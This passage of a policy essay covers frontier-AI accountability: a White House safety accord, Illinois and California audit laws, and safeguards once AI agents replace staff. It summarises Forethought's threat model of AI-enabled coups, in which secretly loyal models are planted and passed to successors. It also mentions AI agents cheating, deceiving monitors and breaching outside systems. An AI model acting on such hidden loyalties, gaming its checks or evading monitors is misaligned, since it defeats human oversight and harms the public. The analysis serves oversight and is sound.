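The accord goes further in substance than SB 53, which does not require an outside auditor or an independent board committee, but its legal form is close to that of a company policy. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Each signatory can decide for itself what counts as independent, and the accord does not expressly empower the auditor or the committee to stop a release.

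The accord still has some value. It includes Meta and xAI, whose reporting policies scored poorly in 2025. Because rivals signed the same text, each company has slightly less reason to fear that caution will put it at a disadvantage. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open turning the commitments into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu. But a company can't rely on its rivals to comply if it can't see what they do. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which showed how little the accord settles about what evaluators may learn.

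Companies keep making voluntary promises about AI. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the negotiations took two months.

Staff can use such promises as drafts for stronger ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have publicly agreed to outside audits, so their employees could ask them to add the four layers to their SB 53 frameworks. The audit commitment might read, "We will not release a frontier model until an auditor chosen by the independent directors has reported to them in writing on our controls." A company that intends to keep the agreement it signed in September would give up little by adding this. A large developer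 covered by SB 53 would break the law if it violated the commitment, and the 60-day notice clause would stop management from removing it just before a release.

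## Safeguards when few staff remain

Most safeguards depend on people inside the company. Sixty days' notice of a change to a safety rule is useful only if someone who understands the change can object to it. Whistleblower laws need employees who witness wrongdoing, reporting channels need employees to use them, and elected board seats need employees to vote. If AI agents replace those people, a safeguard can stay in force for years without constraining anyone.

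### What a handful of people could still do

Suppose that 40 people now see the results of a company's tests for dangerous AI abilities, and that after automation only four people direct the agents that run the tests. If each person who sees a hidden danger has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% with 40 people but only 19% with four. To bring it back to 87%, each of the four would have to be eight times as likely to report. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. The real loss could be larger, because management chooses who stays and has little reason to keep known critics.

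Whistleblower laws would still protect the four employees. They would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, because they would be responsible for the risks that the agents test for. But if the company put a single executive in charge of all the agents, the only witness might be the person whose conduct needed reporting. An agent that raised an alarm would have no legal protection, and the company could retrain it.

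An anonymous reporting channel offers little anonymity when only four people could have filed the report. The company could let agents file reports too, but someone would have to read them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of runs. At that rate, a company running 100,000 similar jobs a week would get 2,400 reports, far more than four people could investigate.

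A charter right to elect a director can outlast the workforce, but four remaining employees who depend on management for their jobs are poorly placed to use it. Staff could ask for a clause that gives former employees a vote, or that passes the right to an outside body when the workforce falls below a set number. Former employees or an outside body could not take over joint bargaining in the same way. A strike by the four could still be effective, but only until AI agents could direct other agents.

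Process commitments weaken the least when few staff remain, because an outside test before release depends more on the evaluator than on employees. But the evaluator may still rely on an insider to tell them if the company supplied an old version of the model.

### What leaders could do without their staff

Employees can also refuse to carry out an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that this possibility limits every leader's power. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce to cooperate with them. AI that could do all of those jobs would remove that need, and its developers could make it obey one person.

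The report describes three ways this could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They could build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to one person. Or they could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Hidden loyalties are a particular danger at AI companies. A chief executive with a workforce of obedient AI agents could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, without any human employee having to know. Those models could do the same to their successors, until some of them ended up controlling military equipment.

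In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and teaches it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would reduce productivity. Planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so the new workforce would do it when asked. The engineers had a chance to shape their replacements only while the company still needed them.

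The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Two of the three routes also require governments or armed forces to adopt it. But smaller abuses would need much less. With obedient AI agents running safety tests, an executive could hide a failed test without relying on human testers to stay silent, as executives must today.

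Human staff have never been a reliable check on misconduct by their employers, as the long-running emissions fraud at Volkswagen shows. An AI workforce might be a better check if it refused every unlawful order. Whether it refused would depend on who wrote its rules and whether anyone else could verify that it followed them.

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI. Developers would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Contracts with governments would include similar limits, and no single official would control enough military AI to stage a coup.

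A model with a secret loyalty could pass ordinary tests, so Forethought also wants independent auditors to look for hidden objectives. They would need access to the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the code and its full history. Methods for finding such loyalties still need research. If a company refuses to give outsiders this much access, Forethought suggests giving an internal team more access than the external one, but that again relies on staff.

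The third remedy is to share access to powerful AI. For instance, employees and auditors could both use the company's best AI research models, so that nobody could create a hidden loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. But sharing also gives more people a chance to steal or misuse a model, so Forethought would limit the most dangerous capabilities to trusted parties and have several of them monitor how those capabilities are used.

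A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that a government cannot, on its own, change the terms of service for the AI it buys, and that other powerful people would resist losing access to information or a say in decisions. It also expects many potential offenders to act only if they have an easy opportunity. That is a guess about human behaviour, but a good reason to put obstacles in place early.

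Forethought adds that employees should keep their influence over AI development even when AI could replace them, but it says little about how. Staff could ask now for four arrangements that would preserve some of that influence or serve the same purpose without relying on employees.

### Auditors who see what employees see

An outside evaluator usually sees what the company decides to provide, while an employee may also come across a worried message from a colleague or notice that someone cancelled a test. In September, Sam Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators (quoted in Koch), which could replace part of what human witnesses do.

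Staff should get the phrase defined in writing. A useful definition would give auditors accounts on the company's internal systems, access to the agents' logs and the right to test unreleased models. It would also let them talk to any employee without a manager present. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who dealt with METR shows why staff need written permission for such conversations.

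The auditors would need their own AI to search the logs, because agents produce far more text than people can read. If they used the audited company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could lead it to conceal the evidence. Forethought advises armed forces to use several AI suppliers for a similar reason. The auditors could use a competitor's model, run on isolated computers so that the competitor learned nothing.

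Management could weaken the audit by choosing a friendly auditor or threatening not to renew the contract. A fixed term of several years would help, as would requiring an outsider's consent to dismiss the auditor. Security restrictions are harder to judge. Auditors with an employee's access could steal secrets, so a company can reasonably require them to work on its premises and forbid copying. But these restrictions could also make a serious investigation impossible, so someone other than management should settle disputes about them.

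### Records that outsiders can inspect

Auditors reviewing a decision months later need to know who made it and on what evidence. For each major decision, the company could record the test results, the advice, the people who approved it and the instructions they gave to agents. Automation makes the instructions easier to record, because executives usually have to give them to agents in a form that a computer can store, whereas they can pressure an engineer in person without leaving a trace.

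An outsider can check, without reading a record, that nobody has altered it. The company computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and sends it to the outsider the same day. Forethought recommends fingerprinting finished models, and the method works equally well for documents. Fingerprinting cannot detect that the company never made a record. Numbering the records in sequence would expose later deletions, and automatic logging would give managers less say over what to include.

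The company could still make the real decision in a private conversation and record only the result. Logs of an agent's reasoning may also become less informative. Koch points out that OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor. A records rule should therefore cover agents' actions, such as the files they changed and the systems they contacted, as well as their written reasoning.

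Someone must also have the right to open the records without management's permission, because management could refuse access when the records matter most. A contract could let the auditor open them at any time and require the company to keep them for ten years, even if it retires the model.

### A minimum number of human approvals

A company could require several people to approve its most dangerous steps. Forethought suggests this for access to models without safeguards. The same rule could apply to starting the largest training runs, switching off a monitor and giving agents internet access during a hacking test. Forethought also wants different human teams to control different stages of development, even after full automation.

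If five approvers each had a 70% chance of agreeing to an improper request and decided independently, all five would agree only 17% of the time. This protection disappears if the executive making the request can pick five people who always agree. The approvers' independence therefore matters more than their number. At least one should work outside the company, and management should not be able to replace any of them while a request is pending.

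The approvers also need time to review each request. Someone with 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so the rule should cover only a few major steps. Those steps should be technically impossible to take without the approvers' consent. Otherwise an executive could tell the agents to proceed without it.

Waiting for five people to approve a step would slow managers down, and they may object that a competitor would move faster. This disadvantage is real but small if such steps are rare and the approvers have a deadline, such as 48 hours. If the approvers don't answer in time, that should count as a refusal, since automatic approval would reward an executive for keeping them uninformed.

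A rule requiring staff approval would keep some employees necessary even after AI could do their technical work. The rule should set a minimum number of qualified approvers, with outsiders filling any vacancies, because requiring the consent of "the safety team" offers little protection when the team has one member.

### Reports that the company itself must make

A law can also place the duty to report on the company, so that reporting does not depend on an employee's courage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

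Such a duty needs someone who can discover that a company has stayed silent. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Victims and investigators could notice these incidents because the agents had reached systems outside the company. If a model deceived its monitors but stayed within the company's own systems, there might be no outside witness.

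Automation could also delay incident reports. If an AI monitor detects an incident and no person reads its alert for a month, the company could argue that it did not "learn" of the incident until then. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the reporting period when any of the company's systems records the facts. Companies could instead lobby for narrower definitions of an incident. Illinois, like California, already excludes most losses of control that injure nobody.

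### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as part of SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Every year, each company must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor still has less access than an employee, seeing only what the audit requires, and so might not come across anything unexpected.

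The audit checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's main section, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass while taking serious risks. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. That assessment would be especially useful at a company where a few people direct thousands of agents.

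The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. An auditor could therefore find a serious problem, and officials might see only a blacked-out paragraph and a description of why the company removed it. No provision expressly requires the auditor to warn the state directly, and the company may require confidentiality.

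Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act may add little for human witnesses beyond California's SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version that the Senate passed, closely followed SB 53 in its rules on whistleblowers and anonymous channels.

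In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill that, according to Legal Dive, would have required audits from 2026. On 9 September 2026 he signed two narrower bills about auditing, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

| Law | Main effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028 |
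| California SB 813 | A state agency sets the criteria for designating expert auditors | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may carry out certain AI audits | From 1 January 2029 |

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. This gives companies less reason to volunteer, but stops a lenient auditor from selling them legal protection.

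SB 813 also gives staff a way to influence the standards, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers could press for access to agents' logs and for interviews without managers present.

AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. But CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators dropped a rule from earlier versions that would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, so an auditor who hopes to work there soon after the audit still has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees from retaliation for whistleblowing, which will matter more as they become some of the few people who see inside an automated company.

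### Whether 2028 is early enough

SB 315 sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. If a company hires its auditor late in 2028, the public may not see a report until 2029. AI will match the best human researchers by then if the shortest forecasts are right. If full automation comes in 2040, Illinois will have had about twelve years to improve its audits. Congress could also override the Act before the first audit takes place.

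Yearly audits are also slow relative to AI development, since a company could train, use and replace a model between two visits. Giving auditors continuous access to internal systems would address this better than only starting the audits earlier.

Still, an auditor who starts in 2027 can ask experienced employees which records are unreliable and where managers really make decisions, while one who starts after those employees have left may have to learn this from the company's agents. Staff could ask their employer to hire an auditor in 2027 on the Illinois terms, with broader access. The large developers will have to pay for an audit a year later anyway, and several promised outside audits in the White House accord.

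### If some staff stay essential

Human witnesses may not disappear that quickly. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers, who remain scarce. If AI continues to lag in some kinds of research judgment, a few of these researchers could keep their leverage for years after most colleagues have lost theirs.

Each of them might also know more than an employee does today, because someone who directs hundreds of agents sees more of the company's work. In the earlier example, suppose this knowledge raised each person's chance of reporting a hidden danger from 5% to 20%. The chance that at least one of the four would report it would then rise from 19% to 59%.

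But the people the company needs most may not be the ones who see the danger. A researcher who chooses the next training method may never look at the results of a biological weapons test. Many of those who remain will also own large amounts of stock, and management can try to satisfy them individually.

This is a good reason to keep whistleblower laws and reporting channels, but not to delay the replacements. The two also work better together. An auditor may never find the important page among millions of pages of logs, but an employee who remembers the date of a strange test result can point to it. If the log confirms the employee's account, the company will find it much harder to dismiss the warning as a misunderstanding.
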